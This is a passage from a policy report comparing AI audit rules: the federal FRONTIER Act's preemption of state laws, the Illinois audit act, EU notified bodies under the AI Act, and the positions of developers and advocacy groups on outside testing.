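The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reports. This would probably displace the Illinois audit requirement, though lawyers could argue about whether an existing duty is "new". The Act sets no end date for these limits on state law. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

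California's two laws would have a better chance of surviving, because they put their duties on auditors instead of developers. New York City's hiring law would probably survive too, since the bill lets states and cities regulate how businesses use AI.

Illinois prepared for a federal law by letting developers comply with its act by following federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent to its own. To qualify, those rules must require independent audits. The federal bill would be much tougher on a developer determined to refuse an audit. A year's refusal could cost up to $365 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois, and a court could order the developer to comply. State attorneys general who opted in could also sue.

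### How the EU supervises its assessment bodies

The EU's AI Act relies on "notified bodies", private or public organisations that certify products before they go on sale. TÜV Rheinland had the same role for breast implants. Each member state names an authority that examines applicants, designates those that qualify and monitors them afterwards. A notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses, of that company's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The company still usually chooses and pays the body.

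If a notified body no longer meets the requirements, the national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. The authority must then review the certificates the body has issued and make the body suspend or withdraw any it should not have granted. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, leaves open what happens to earlier approvals when an assessor loses its status. The European Commission can also investigate a body's competence and, if the member state does not act, suspend or withdraw the designation itself. Notified bodies that break their obligations face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

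If an AI system needs a certificate and a notified body refuses to issue one, the maker cannot legally sell the system in the EU until it gets one. Finding a more lenient body is harder than in a normal audit market, because notified bodies must tell one another about the approvals they refuse.

Few AI systems need such a certificate, however. Among the uses that the act lists as high-risk, only some biometric systems may require a notified body. Medical devices and other products that contain AI go through the checks that already exist for those products. The makers of most other high-risk systems assess their own systems. If the vendor in the benefits example sold its fraud score in Europe, the score would probably count as high-risk, but the vendor could declare that it met the requirements without an outside assessment. Notified bodies also do not assess general-purpose models.

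The high-risk rules are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, such as hiring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### What companies and campaigners want

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois act and called it one of the country's strongest frontier AI safety laws. On the day the Illinois House passed it, the company also published a voluntary governance framework designed to match the rules of California, New York and Illinois, according to Crowell & Moring. The endorsement shows that a leading developer can accept a yearly outside audit, but it is weaker evidence that the audit will be demanding, because the act lets OpenAI write much of the standard and caps the fine at a sum too small to matter much to the company.

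Anthropic has asked for more, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In 2024 the company expected some form of outside testing to become a legal requirement, but wanted industry, government and academics to experiment first. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was comparing frontier models to aircraft and arguing that they should have to pass technical tests and audits. He said the authorities should block or reverse the release of models that fail. He wanted mandatory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research done by AI.

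Under both the Illinois text and the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer could release a model after a bad audit unless the federal government found an imminent catastrophic risk. In both US texts, the developer redacts and publishes the auditor's report. Anthropic's proposal would instead have the evaluator publish its own review of the developer's risk report, including a judgement on whether the redactions were appropriate. The evaluator would still have to keep confidential information secret, so the proposal would not necessarily have made METR's redacted evidence public.

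Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, sponsored California's SB 813. Various AI safety groups supported the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it. They took these positions on the summer version, which still included the commission and its two standards. It is unclear whether the opposition led lawmakers to remove them.

A safety group complained that the federal draft by Obernolte and Trahan did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call reported in June.

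The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act would help even less with everyday harms because both, like California's SB 53, concentrate on catastrophes. Neither would cover the wrongly frozen payments in the benefits example. AB 1405 could apply to an auditor of the fraud score if the audit checked whether the tool's controls complied with a California law, but the vendor would need a reason other than AB 1405 to order the audit.
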